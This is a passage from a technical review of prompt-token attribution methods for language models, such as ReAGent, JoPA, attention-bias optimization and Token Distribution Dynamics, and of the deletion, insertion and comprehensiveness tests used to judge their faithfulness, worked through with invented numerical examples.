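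Zhao and Shan compared replacements predicted by RoBERTa with random words on six models. Depending on the model, the method took an average of 108 to 364 steps to meet the stopping rule with RoBERTa's predictions, and 3,126 to 4,878 with random words. Each step needs one call to score the edit and another to check the stopping rule, and the method averages three runs. For prompts that average 35 to 50 tokens, it therefore needs roughly 650 to 2,200 calls even with RoBERTa, while leave-one-out would need about 50.

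The reason to use RoBERTa's guesses is speed. In Zhao and Shan's results, random words had higher soft comprehensiveness than RoBERTa's guesses on all six models, although they write that the alternatives performed poorly. The number of steps may explain the difference, because the running totals keep growing and a longer run concentrates the scores on fewer tokens.

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) keeps the edited prompt close to the original in another way, by adding random noise to token embeddings. For each token, it searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's top prediction unchanged. It then applies the smallest of these amounts to each token in turn and uses the drop in the target's probability as the score. Every token gets the same amount of noise, so the comparison is fair in that sense. But a slightly noisy embedding of "movies" still mostly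 represents "movies", so the score measures how sensitive the prediction is to small errors in that embedding. This makes it closer to a gradient than to the effect of removing the token.

### Searching for combinations

Chang and colleagues deal with redundancy by looking for the set of k tokens whose joint removal hurts the response most. Their method is joint prompt attribution, or JoPA, which they called XPrompt in 2024. It multiplies the prompt by a mask m with a 0 for each removed token and a 1 for each token that stays, and looks for the mask that maximizes

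p(y | x) − p(y | m ⊙ x), with exactly k zeros in m

where x is the prompt and y is the model's original response. For k = 2, the best mask in the Galileo example removes "two" and "movies".

Trying every combination of tokens would take too long, since a 100-token prompt has 161,700 sets of three. JoPA therefore computes a gradient once and starts by removing the k tokens where it is largest. It then repeatedly tries putting one removed token back and taking out another, and keeps the swap only if the probability of the original response falls. The sampling rule makes tokens with large gradients more likely to be taken out but, oddly, also more likely to be put back.

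This search can get stuck on the problem it was designed to solve. Suppose it starts by removing "about" and "Galileo", neither of which affects the choice of verb. It needs two swaps to reach "two" and "movies", but the first swap removes only one of these redundant words, so the probability doesn't fall and JoPA rejects the swap. In real models, removing one redundant word usually has a small effect that the search can follow, but this effect shrinks as the redundancy gets stronger.

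Chang and colleagues removed three tokens from each prompt in tests on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2. On a dataset of news summaries, the probability of the original response fell to 60% of its starting value with JoPA's choices, 91% with leave-one-out and 94% with random tokens. On a dataset of general instructions, it fell to 55% with JoPA and 60% with leave-one-out, a much smaller gap. JoPA searches for tokens that lower this probability, so it has a built-in advantage on this measure. The wording and meaning of newly generated responses also changed more with JoPA, which is better evidence because the search doesn't optimize for either.

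The reported speed advantage is less meaningful. JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt, while leave-one-out, run with the software library Captum, took 20 to 30 minutes. But leave-one-out needs only one pass per prompt token, because a decoder-only model can compute the probability of a known response in a single pass. So most of the gap must come from how the comparison ran leave-one-out.

JoPA also returns a set of tokens instead of a score for each token. If k is 3 and only two words matter, the third may be included only because the set must have three members.

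### Removing a token's information

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* gives a formula for removing a token's information instead of the token itself. For a response r and a prompt p, the score of the token at position i is

A_i = log [ P(r | p) / P(r | p without the value of token i) ]

The position stays in the prompt, but its content is unknown. The denominator is therefore an average over every token v in the vocabulary:

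P(r | p without the value of token i) = Σ_v P(r | p with v at position i) · B(v)

B(v) is the probability that v fills the gap, given the words on both sides. A decoder-only model can't give this number directly, because it only predicts forward, but Bayes' rule provides it:

B(v) ∝ P(v | earlier tokens) · P(later tokens | earlier tokens and v)

In a hypothetical example, only "movies" and "movie" can fill the gap in "The ___ about Galileo". After "The", the model gives "movies" a probability of 1% and "movie" 3%. The probability that "about Galileo" comes next is 0.3% after "The movies" and 0.1% after "The movie". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.003% in both cases, so each word has a B of 1/2. With the invented logits from the first section, the probability of "were" is 0.844 after "movies" and 0.114 after "movie". The average is 0.479, so the score of "movies" is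 log(0.844 / 0.479), or about 0.57. Replacing "movies" directly with "movie" gave a score of 2.00.

This average has the advantage of weighting each edited prompt by its probability under the model, but it does not solve the redundancy problem. In "The two ___ about Galileo", almost every likely word is plural, so the average is close to the original probability and "movies" gets a score near zero. "Two" also scores near zero when "movies" is present.

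The paper proposes using the entropy of B, which measures how widely the probability spreads over possible replacements, to tell redundant tokens from irrelevant ones. When a token scores near zero, low entropy means that the rest of the prompt already implies it, while high entropy means that many tokens could take its place without changing the response. This works when the context fully determines the word, but it would not work for "movies", because "films", "books" and "plays" would also fit. The entropy would be high even though "two" already shows that the word is plural.

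Scores can also be negative, meaning other tokens would have made the response more likely. One prompt gave a small Llama model a passage about the Cassini space probe, labelled "Passage", and asked for the launch year. The model's answer rambled, and the second half of "Passage", the token "age", had a negative score. The most likely replacement was "entence", as in "Sentence". Changing the label to "Sentence" produced a coherent answer, and so did the nonsense label "Passentence".

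The calculation is very slow because it takes one pass for every vocabulary token at every prompt position, which is a million passes for 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000. The paper suggests summing only over the most likely replacements, which would make the method practical for more prompts. The method also needs the model's probabilities for the prompt's own words, which are easy to get from a model running locally but not from a chatbot.

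### Sampling from closed models

Many commercial models return only the text of their responses. They also usually pick each token at random from the next-token distribution, so two responses to the same prompt can differ by chance. A single response to an edited prompt is therefore very weak evidence of the edit's effect.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare groups of responses instead. Their distribution-based sensitivity analysis swaps a word for a near neighbour, in practice a synonym suggested by GPT-4. It samples, say, 40 responses to the original prompt and 40 to the edited one, and turns each response into an embedding that represents its meaning. It then computes the energy distance between the two groups:

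E = 2 · (average distance between the groups) − (average distance within the original group) − (average distance within the edited group)

If the average distances are 0.30 between the groups, 0.20 within the original group and 0.24 within the edited one, E is 2 × 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.24 = 0.16. To test whether 0.16 is more than chance, the method hundreds of times splits all 80 responses at random into two new groups and recomputes E. The p-value is the share of random splits with an E at least as large as the real one.

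This is a sound way to separate an edit's effect from ordinary sampling variation, and TokenSHAP has no equivalent step. The method then averages the results over several synonyms, which is reasonable for E but not for the p-values. If one synonym has a p-value of 0.001 and two others have 0.5, the average is 0.33, which hides the strong effect. Testing every word also produces false positives. In a 100-word prompt where no word matters, with one test per word, about five p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance.

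A bigger limitation is that swapping in a synonym measures how much the response depends on the choice of word, not how much the word contributes. Replacing "movies" with "films" keeps the plural, as "books" did in the first section, so "movies" should score about zero. The method can still be useful in an audit. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a legal question where the model's advice changes with the name of the accused, and replacing the name is the right way to test for that.

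Rauba and colleagues also ranked the words of a prompt by sensitivity in seven models and found little agreement; the rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14. They take this as evidence that the models respond to different words. But in their medical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect. When most of the effects in a ranking are indistinguishable from chance, two rankings will disagree even if the models behave identically.

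### Lowering or reweighting attention

Another way to avoid choosing a replacement word is to leave the prompt unchanged and alter the model's attention to it. AtMan does this one token at a time, lowering the token's attention scores, running the model and measuring how the output changes. This resembles leave-one-out but leaves no gap in the sentence. It has the same weakness, since the model can still use "movies" when "two" is suppressed.

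AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry published in 2025, uses removals only for training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, describe it as learning a coefficient for each attention head from the results of ablations, or removals of parts of the input. The score is then a weighted sum of attention weights:

score(i) = Σ_h c_h · a_h(i)

Here a_h(i) is the attention that head h gives to token i, and c_h is the head's coefficient. Suppose "The" gets attention of 0.8 from one head and 0.1 from another, while "movies" gets 0.2 and 0.9. A plain average gives "The" a score of 0.45 and "movies" 0.55. If the ablations show that only the second head affects outputs, with coefficients of 0 and 1, the scores become 0.1 for "The" and 0.9 for "movies".

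Unlike raw attention, AT2 distinguishes useful heads from useless ones. Once it has its coefficients, it takes little more compute than raw attention. But it still ignores the value vectors and the choice of target.

A linear model also fits redundant words poorly. In the Galileo example, removing "two" or "movies" alone has an effect of 0, and removing both has an effect of 1. The best least-squares fit to these three results gives each word a score of 1/3. It therefore predicts an effect of 1/3 for removing either word alone and 2/3 for removing both, and all three are wrong.

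### Attention Bias Optimization

Zhang and colleagues' method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), adjusts the attention to all tokens at once. It grew out of an experiment with a prompt whose messages gave three contradictory passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The model initially answered "Yin". When the researchers increased the attention to the second message, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to 40% and it became the model's answer. They concluded that if more attention to a token makes an output more likely, the token is important for that output.

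ABO gives each prompt token i a number α_i, its bias, and adds it to the token's attention score before the softmax, in every head and layer. A bias of 1 multiplies the token's attention by e, or about 2.7, before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. Two tokens with equal weights of 0.5 would go to 0.73 and 0.27. The method then looks for biases that make this loss small:

L(α) = −log p_α(target) + λ · Σ_i σ(α_i), with σ(α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α))

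The first term falls when the biases make the target more probable. The second penalizes high biases. For each token, this penalty is almost 0 if the bias is very negative, λ/2 if it is 0, and almost λ if it is very large. Zhang and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 1.

The optimization begins with random biases. Each step computes the loss and its gradient with a forward and a backward pass, then moves every bias slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The penalty has a slope of λ/4 at a bias of 0, so with λ = 0.4, a bias at 0 rises only if that raises the target's log-probability by more than 0.1 per unit of bias. Otherwise it falls. The optimization stops after 50 to 200 steps, or earlier if the target's probability settles. The saliency scores are the magnitudes of the final biases, rescaled to add up to one.

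The loss is flawed because no finite set of biases minimizes it. Lowering every bias by the same amount reduces the penalty without changing the target's probability, since softmax gives the same output when all its inputs shift equally. The optimizer can keep reducing the loss this way indefinitely, so the scores depend on where the biases started and when the optimization stopped. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between runs, but attribute this to the complicated shape of the target's likelihood.

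A more basic objection is that ABO measures what extra attention to a token would do, which can differ from what the token did. Suppose a head already gives "movies" 99% of its attention, and "movies" supplies the whole preference for "were". An attention weight a changes with its bias at a rate of a(1 − a), which is 0.0099 here, so a small increase in the bias barely raises the attention. A token with 10% of the attention in a similar head has a rate of 0.09, about nine times as high. This favors raising the second token's bias, although removing "movies" would weaken the prediction far more. It is the same saturation problem that gradients have, but in the attention weights.

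Increasing the attention to a token can have a large effect even when the token had little influence on the original answer, as Zhang and colleagues' work on arithmetic problems shows. They picked 50 problems that a model had got wrong because it misread or overlooked a word, such as "remaining" in "25% of the remaining". They chose the overlooked words by hand and increased the attention to them, and the model then solved 45 of the 50. According to Zhang and colleagues, these words had too little influence on the original answers. The extra attention had a large effect because the model had overlooked them.

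This doesn't prove that ABO would give "remaining" a high score for the original wrong answer, since the added attention favoured the correct one. The criticism is also weaker when the model is already nearly certain of the target, because the penalty then makes ABO measure something close to reliance. If the model gives the target a probability of 99.9%, the first term of the loss can fall by only 0.001, so the penalty mostly determines the biases. It pushes them down, and the ones that stay high belong to tokens whose loss of attention would hurt the prediction. For less certain predictions, the score mixes reliance with potential influence and doesn't show how much of each it contains.

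ABO beat six other methods on prompts with a message hidden in irrelevant text, so its scores can be useful despite these problems. Lowering the attention to a token, as AtMan does, measures the token's effect more directly.

### Access, calls and replacements

The table compares the methods for a prompt of n tokens. A call is one pass through the model or, for the methods that need only text, one generated response.

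| Method | Access needed | Model calls | What happens to a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probabilities or text | n + 1 | Deletion, or any chosen replacement |
| Exact Shapley value | Probabilities or text | 2ⁿ | Deletion, or any chosen replacement |
| TokenSHAP | Text | n + 1, plus one per random subset | Deletion |
| ReAGent | Probabilities | Roughly 650 to 2,200 on average | RoBERTa's guess |
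| Noiser | Embeddings and probabilities | At least 10 per token | Noise added to the embedding |
| JoPA | Gradients and probabilities | One backward pass, plus one call per proposed swap | Masking with zeros |
| Probabilistic attribution | Probabilities for prompt and response | n × vocabulary size | Average over all possible tokens |
| Distribution-based sensitivity | Text | About 120 per word, with three synonyms and 40 samples each | Synonym or other near neighbour |
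| AtMan | Attention scores and probabilities | n + 1 | Stays in place with less attention |
| AT2 | Attention weights | 1, after training on ablations | Stays in place; removals only in training |
| ABO | Attention scores and gradients | Up to 50–200 forward and backward passes | Stays in place with more or less attention |

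## How can a model's predictions at each position be turned into saliency scores?

A decoder-only model makes a prediction after every token of a prompt, not just the last. Token Distribution Dynamics (TDD), which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns these predictions into saliency scores. If the preference for "were" over "was" rises after a certain word, TDD attributes the rise to that word.

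### Reading hidden states through the output layer

TDD starts from a premise about the output layer, the matrix W that turns the last position's hidden state into logits. Feng and colleagues hold that W can turn the hidden state of any token, at any layer, into a meaningful distribution over the vocabulary:

p_i^ℓ = softmax(W · x_i^ℓ)

Here x_i^ℓ is the hidden state of token i after layer ℓ.

The idea comes from the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. Nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's output layer to its intermediate layers and found that the resulting predictions mostly improved with depth. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the prediction was "oreceptor" in early layers and became "oregressive" in later ones.

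Feng and colleagues extended this to every position in the prompt and to five models: GPT-2, GPT-J, BLOOM, Pythia and LLaMA2. In their examples, intermediate layers of LLaMA2 continue "Some" as "Someone" or "Somewhere", and "Some boys discover" with "themselves". They also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each layer's distribution and the final layer's on sentences from BLiMP, a collection of 67 grammar datasets, and found that on average it fell fairly steadily with depth.

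This is weaker evidence than it looks. The divergence has to reach zero at the final layer, where a distribution is compared with itself, and a falling average doesn't show that the earlier distributions mean much. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens breaks down on several models, including BLOOM and a small OPT model. In more than half of those models' layers, the top guess was often just the input token. On GPT-Neo, the lens also systematically favored some words over others until the very end of the network. Feng and colleagues tested TDD on larger BLOOM and OPT models.

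Later methods correct for the differences between layers. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues learns a separate transformation for each layer, and the Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses each layer's average effect on the final one. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the words a logit lens or tuned lens decodes show what information can be recovered from a hidden state, and the model may never use that information.

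TDD's formulas use only the final layer, where applying W gives the model's actual next-token prediction. This works at every position because language models are trained by scoring their predictions at every position. TDD depends on the assumption that the change in these predictions when a token is added shows how much that token matters to the prediction at the end.

### The forward, backward and bidirectional scores

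Let r_i be the model's preference for the target after the first i tokens:

r_i = p_i(target) − p_i(alternative)

The forward score of a token is the change in this preference when the token arrives:

forward(1) = r_1, and forward(i) = r_i − r_{i−1} for every later token

The probabilities below are invented, except for the 84% and 11% in the last row, which come from the invented logits in the first section.

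| Text so far | P("were") | P("was") | Preference | Forward score of newest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The movies | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| The movies about | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| The movies about Galileo | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The backward score rebuilds the prompt from its end. The model first gets only the last token, then the last two, and so on. Let s_i be the preference when the model sees tokens i to n, where n is the length of the prompt:

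backward(n) = s_n, and backward(i) = s_i − s_{i+1} for every earlier token

| Text the model sees | P("were") | P("was") | Preference | Backward score of added token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| about Galileo | 0.03 | 0.13 | −0.10 | 0.19 |
| movies about Galileo | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| The movies about Galileo | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.08 |

"Galileo" gets a negative score here because a single name on its own calls for "was". Adding "movies" turns the preference around.

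The bidirectional score is the sum of the two.

| Token | Forward | Backward | Bidirectional |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| movies | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| about | −0.18 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Galileo | 0.73 | −0.29 | 0.44 |
| Total | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.46 |

All three scores are signed, and exchanging the target and the alternative reverses every sign.

TDD also works without an alternative token, by setting the alternative's probability to zero. To explain a group of words, it adds up their probabilities. Feng and colleagues later use this sum to look for the parts of a prompt that trigger toxic or negative text.

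### Why the scores add up

The forward and backward scores each add up to 0.73, the preference after the full prompt. This always happens, because the intermediate terms cancel:

r_1 + (r_2 − r_1) + … + (r_n − r_{n−1}) = r_n

s_n + (s_{n−1} − s_n) + … + (s_1 − s_2) = s_1

Both r_n and s_1 are the preference after the full prompt, so the two totals are equal and the bidirectional scores add up to twice that amount. The intermediate preferences cancel, so the sum would be the same even if they were random numbers. As with integrated gradients, a correct total does not show that the method has divided it correctly among the tokens.

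The formulas also assume that the preference is zero before the model sees any tokens. This is harmless for "were" and "was", which are both unlikely at the start of a text, but it can cause large errors with groups of words. In Feng and colleagues' toxicity experiment, the target is a list of toxic words and the alternative is all other tokens. If toxic words have a total probability of 5%, the preference is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90. As written, the forward formula adds a number like this to the first token's score, and the backward formula adds one to the last token's score, whatever those tokens are. Subtracting the model's preference for an empty prompt would fix this.

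### One order out of many

A token's backward score is what it adds when tokens join the prompt in order from last to first. A Shapley value averages the same quantity over all possible orders, and a four-token prompt has 24 of them.

The difference matters when tokens are redundant. In "The two movies about Galileo", where either "two" or "movies" was enough, each word had a Shapley value of 1/2. In the backward order, "movies" is added first, so it scores 1 and "two" scores 0. If the model needed both words, the backward order would give 0 to "movies" and 1 to "two". In a long prompt that states the same fact twice, the second statement would tend to get the credit, even if the model relied on the first.

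The forward score also uses an order, from first to last. A decoder-only model's prediction after "The movies" doesn't depend on what follows, so deleting "about Galileo" wouldn't change it. Half the bidirectional score therefore estimates the Shapley value from two orders, where removing a token means deleting it.

The two orders, out of 24 possible, are each other's reverse, so each token in a pair comes first exactly once. If tokens interact only in pairs, the average of the two scores is exactly the Shapley value. If larger groups interact, the average can be far from it. Suppose that A, B and C appear in the prompt in that order, and that the preference is 1 when the model sees all three and 0 otherwise. The forward score gives everything to C and the backward score gives everything to A. The average is therefore 1/2 for A, 1/2 for C and 0 for B, because B is in the middle, while the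 Shapley values are 1/3 each.

Feng and colleagues justify adding the scores by analogy with neural networks that process text in both directions. The connection to Shapley values is a better reason, but it supports adding them only if both orders measure something relevant to the final prediction, and the forward order often doesn't.

### What the forward score measures at earlier positions

In the invented example, the forward score makes "Galileo", a singular name, the main reason for a plural verb. This happens because the score treats predictions for different places in the sentence as if they were for the same place. After "The movies", the model is predicting the third word, which might be "were". After "The movies about", a verb can't come next, so the preference for a plural verb disappears and the score attributes the loss to "about". A verb fits again after "Galileo", so the score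 attributes the whole preference to that word.

This will happen often, because most words that a model might produce at the end of a prompt would not fit earlier in it. The token that makes the target a plausible next word gets the high saliency score, and frequently that is just the last token.

Feng and colleagues give an example of this. A model continues "This design is quite novel and fantastic. I really" with "like" instead of "hate". Neither "like" nor "hate" is likely right after "is" or "novel", so the forward score can miss what the earlier words contribute. Even "fantastic" would get a score near zero, although it is an obvious reason to write "like".

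They respond with the backward score, which begins with "really" and "I really", then adds the earlier words one by one. Every fragment ends in "really", so "like" and "hate" are always plausible next words, and the score can measure how "fantastic" changes the choice between them. This is a good answer to the problem, but it has its own bias. Because "fantastic" is added before "novel", it gets the credit for any praise that both words express.

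Some evidence suggests that the problem matters in practice. One of the grammar datasets has prompts such as "The sketch of those trucks", where the next word should be "hasn't", to agree with "sketch" rather than "trucks". In one of the two tests that Feng and colleagues ran on this dataset, the forward score did worse than both the backward score and attention rollout on all five models.

The model's architecture gives another reason to doubt the forward score of "movies". Later positions get information from "movies" through attention, and each attention layer uses the hidden states produced by the layer before it. No layer follows the last one, so the last layer's output at "movies" never reaches "Galileo". Overwriting that output would change the prediction for the word after "movies" but not the final choice between "were" and "was". At the final layer, only the last position's distribution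 is integral to how the model generates this choice, although Feng and colleagues describe the distributions in general that way. The forward score of "movies" therefore comes entirely from predictions that had no effect on the output it is supposed to explain. The score can still be informative, since earlier layers contribute to both predictions, but someone would have to check that correlation.

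Part of the problem comes from using probabilities. In the first section's example of a prompt ending in "about the", the logits of "were" and "was" were 0 and −2. The logit difference was 2, the same as after the full prompt, but the probabilities were only about 0.05 and 0.01, a difference of 0.04. A forward score based on logit differences could therefore reflect the effect of "movies" even where no verb fits. Suppose the logit difference is −1 after "The" and 2 after each of the next three words. The forward scores are then −1, 3, 0 and 0, so "movies" scores highest. But training does little to shape a model's preference between two words when both are very unlikely to come next, so real logit differences at such positions might be mostly noise.

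The backward score avoids this problem by always measuring the prediction after the last token. It also leaves no gaps in the middle of a sentence, as deleting a single word does. But its first few fragments can be strange prompts. The preference after "Galileo" alone mostly reflects what tends to follow a name at the start of a text, which has little to do with the original sentence. The score of "about" then measures the change from that preference.

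Adding the forward and backward scores reintroduces the forward score's errors. In the example, the bidirectional score ranks "movies" first but still gives "Galileo" 0.44, although "Galileo" is evidence for "was" according to the backward score. On the grammar benchmark, all three scores beat the gradient and attention methods that Feng and colleagues compared them with, but adding the forward score to the backward one improved results on some models and worsened them on others.

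### Cost

The forward score takes one pass through the model and no gradients, since that pass produces every prediction the score needs. The backward score takes n passes for a prompt of n tokens, because every fragment has a different beginning and the model has to process each one from scratch. The bidirectional score also takes n passes, because the last backward pass covers the full prompt and so provides the predictions the forward score needs.

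Feng and colleagues timed the methods on one graphics processor, with compressed versions of the models above 6 billion parameters.

| Model | Forward | Backward or bidirectional | Contrastive gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.019 s | 0.08 s | 0.11 s |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.14 s | 0.91 s | 0.60 s |
| OPT-30B | 0.62 s | 3.36 s | 2.67 s |

TDD also saves memory because it doesn't store anything for a backward pass. On BLOOM-7B it used 7.1 gigabytes, less than half of what the gradient method needed.

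The backward score takes little compute here only because the benchmark's prompts are short, typically about five words. For a 1,000-token prompt, the fragments it uses contain 500,500 tokens in total, about 500 times as many as the forward score processes. Feng and colleagues contrast TDD's single pass with the n runs of perturbation methods, but only the forward score needs just one pass. The backward score is itself a perturbation method, because computing it involves deleting the beginning of the prompt, running the model again and measuring the change.

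## How is a saliency score tested by replacing tokens in the prompt?

If a saliency method ranks "movies" first, replacing "movies" should change the model's prediction more than replacing the word the method ranks last. Most tests of faithfulness rely on this expectation. They replace tokens in order of their scores, run the model on each edited prompt and record how the prediction changes. The tests differ in the tokens they replace, the replacements they use and what they measure, and these differences can change which method performs best.

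### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve shows the effect of replacing the full prompt's tokens one after another, beginning with the highest-scoring token. An insertion curve starts with every token replaced and shows the effect of restoring the tokens in the same order. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early.

For example, a method might rank the tokens in the five-token prompt "The two movies about Galileo" in the order "movies", "two", "Galileo", "about", "The". We replace tokens with a blank and measure the preference for "were", meaning its share of the combined probability of "were" and "was". The numbers in this example are invented.

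| Tokens replaced or put back | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "movies" | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| also "two" | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| also "Galileo" | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| also "about" | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| also "The" | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.82 |

The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average drop along the deletion curve. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a formula that, for a fixed replacement, comes to

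AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k [f(x) − f(x_k)], for k from 0 to L

Here f is the measured output, x is the full prompt, x_k is the prompt with the top k tokens replaced, and L is the number of steps. The drops in the example are 0, 0.05, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.40, so the AOPC is 1.80 / 6 = 0.30.

These curves come from research on image recognition. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) also replaces regions of an image in the opposite order, least relevant first, and averages the gap between the two curves. This avoids crediting the ranking for an effect of the model's fragility, since a model that fails after any edit will fail in both orders.

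Replacing the least relevant tokens first needs no extra runs if we already have the insertion curve. Replacing the three lowest-ranked tokens gives the same prompt as putting "movies" and "two" back into a blank one. The least-relevant-first curve is therefore the insertion curve read backward, with the same average of 0.82, and the gap between the two replacement orders is 0.82 − 0.60 = 0.22. For a random ranking, the expected gap is zero, because reversing a random order gives another random order.

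To limit the number of passes through the model on long prompts, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read both images and text, sorts the tokens into at most 20 groups and replaces one group at a time. A curve then takes at most 21 passes, however long the prompt is. The paper groups and orders tokens by the absolute value of their scores, which is questionable for signed scores. A token that strongly opposes the target goes into an early group, and replacing it raises the target's probability, so the test penalizes the saliency method for a correct score.

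### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures that need only one cut through the ranking. They were working with text classifiers, and their explanations were rationales, or selected pieces of the input. If m is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted, x is the input and r is the rationale, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

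sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because removing it weakens the prediction, and low sufficiency, because keeping only the rationale does little to weaken it. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better on both measures, which makes it easy to misread results when comparing papers.

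Applying these measures to saliency scores requires choosing how many top tokens count as the rationale. In the example, "movies" alone has a comprehensiveness of 0.05 and a sufficiency of 0.08. It is nearly enough to produce the prediction but hardly necessary, because "two" can replace it. With both words in the rationale, comprehensiveness rises to 0.50 and sufficiency falls to 0. A test that removed only the top token would score this ranking near zero.

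DeYoung and colleagues called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question, and kept these measures separate from agreement with human-marked evidence. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* reports that the evidence people mark doesn't necessarily do well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, even though researchers use it as a gold standard.

### Masking in proportion to the scores

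A ranking doesn't show how far apart the scores are, so "movies" ranks above "two" whether it leads by 0.01 or by 0.9. Zhao and Shan adapted two measures that use the scores themselves, normalized soft comprehensiveness (Soft-NC) and normalized soft sufficiency (Soft-NS). Both need scores between 0 and 1. Soft-NC blanks each token with a probability equal to its score, while Soft-NS keeps each token with that probability. If "movies" has a score of 0.8, Soft-NC blanks it in about 80% of samples and Soft-NS keeps it in about 80%.

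Both compare next-token distributions using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

H(P, P′) = (1/√2) · √( Σ_v (√p(v) − √p′(v))² )

Let H₀ be the distance between the prediction for the original prompt and the prediction for an entirely blank one. Then

Soft-NC = H(original, high-scoring tokens blanked) / H₀

Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H(original, high-scoring tokens kept)) / H₀

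Higher is better for both. Soft-NC can exceed 1, even though it is divided by H₀. Suppose the model can output only "were" or "was", with probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36 after the original prompt and 0.5 each after a blank one. H₀ is then about 0.10. If blanking the high-scoring tokens swaps the two original probabilities, the distance is 0.20 and Soft-NC is about 2.

This happened on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, where Huang and Chan got 1.888 for random scores with Llama, using a version of Soft-NC that corrects for differences in how much each method masks. Taken at face value, this means that blanking some of the prompt at random moved the prediction almost twice as far as blanking all of it. A few prompts with a tiny H₀ could also have inflated the average. Either way, a large Soft-NC is poor evidence that the masked tokens contained what the model needed.

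The Hellinger distance also measures change across the whole distribution, so it suits some saliency scores better than others. A contrastive score for "were" over "was" can correctly be near zero for "Galileo". But if blanking "Galileo" changed the probabilities of other tokens, Soft-NC would give the method a lower score for leaving it in place.

### TDD on grammar prompts

Feng and colleagues tested TDD with hard replacement on 11 of the BLiMP grammar datasets, using five models. In one dataset, a typical prompt is "Raymond is selling this", with "sketch" as the target and "sketches" as the alternative. They replaced tokens with a space in steps of 20% and measured the target's probability relative to the alternative's.

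The two measures are called AOPC and Sufficiency, but neither name has its usual meaning here. This version of AOPC is an insertion test that starts with a prompt of spaces, puts the top tokens back first and averages the preference for the target. This version of Sufficiency is a deletion test that removes the top tokens first, so it is closer to ERASER's comprehensiveness. The table applies each definition to the Galileo example, with "movies" and "two" as the rationale.

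| Measure | What happens to the top tokens | Value | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, original meaning | Replaced first; average drop | 0.30 | Higher |
| Comprehensiveness, ERASER | Removed; drop | 0.50 | Higher |
| Sufficiency, ERASER | Kept alone; drop | 0.00 | Lower |
| "AOPC", TDD | Put back first; average preference | 0.82 | Higher |
| "Sufficiency", TDD | Replaced first; average preference | 0.60 | Lower |

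Like the TDD paper, Pramanik and colleagues use the term AOPC loosely, reporting one AOPC for deletion and another for insertion. They also describe a larger area under the most-relevant-first deletion curve as better. A smaller area is better, so they presumably mean the area over the curve.

These are the results for LLaMA2-7B, in percent, averaged over the 11 datasets. The last column subtracts the deletion result from the insertion result.

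| Method | Insertion ("AOPC") | Deletion ("Sufficiency") | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDD, bidirectional | 65.51 | 52.04 | 13.47 |
| TDD, backward | 63.71 | 53.22 | 10.49 |
| TDD, forward | 62.80 | 52.69 | 10.11 |
| Integrated gradients | 59.95 | 57.11 | 2.84 |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 59.73 | 57.19 | 2.54 |
| Contrastive gradient norm | 59.79 | 57.78 | 2.01 |
| Attention rollout | 59.09 | 60.10 | −1.01 |

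On all five models, the gap is between 9.7 and 18.6 points for the three versions of TDD and below 5 points for every other method. TDD also outperformed the other methods on two larger models, and on longer texts, where GPT-2 had to complete a sentence about a review's sentiment or a news story's topic.

TDD had two advantages over integrated gradients and rollout in this comparison. The first is that the test measured a preference between two tokens, and TDD used both, while integrated gradients explained only the target token and rollout explained no particular token. This accounts for only part of TDD's lead, because when Feng and colleagues ran TDD without the alternative token, the bidirectional version still reached 63.41 on insertion and 54.40 on deletion with LLaMA2-7B. That run doesn't remove the second advantage, which is that TDD's backward score is itself a perturbation method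 and so resembles the test.

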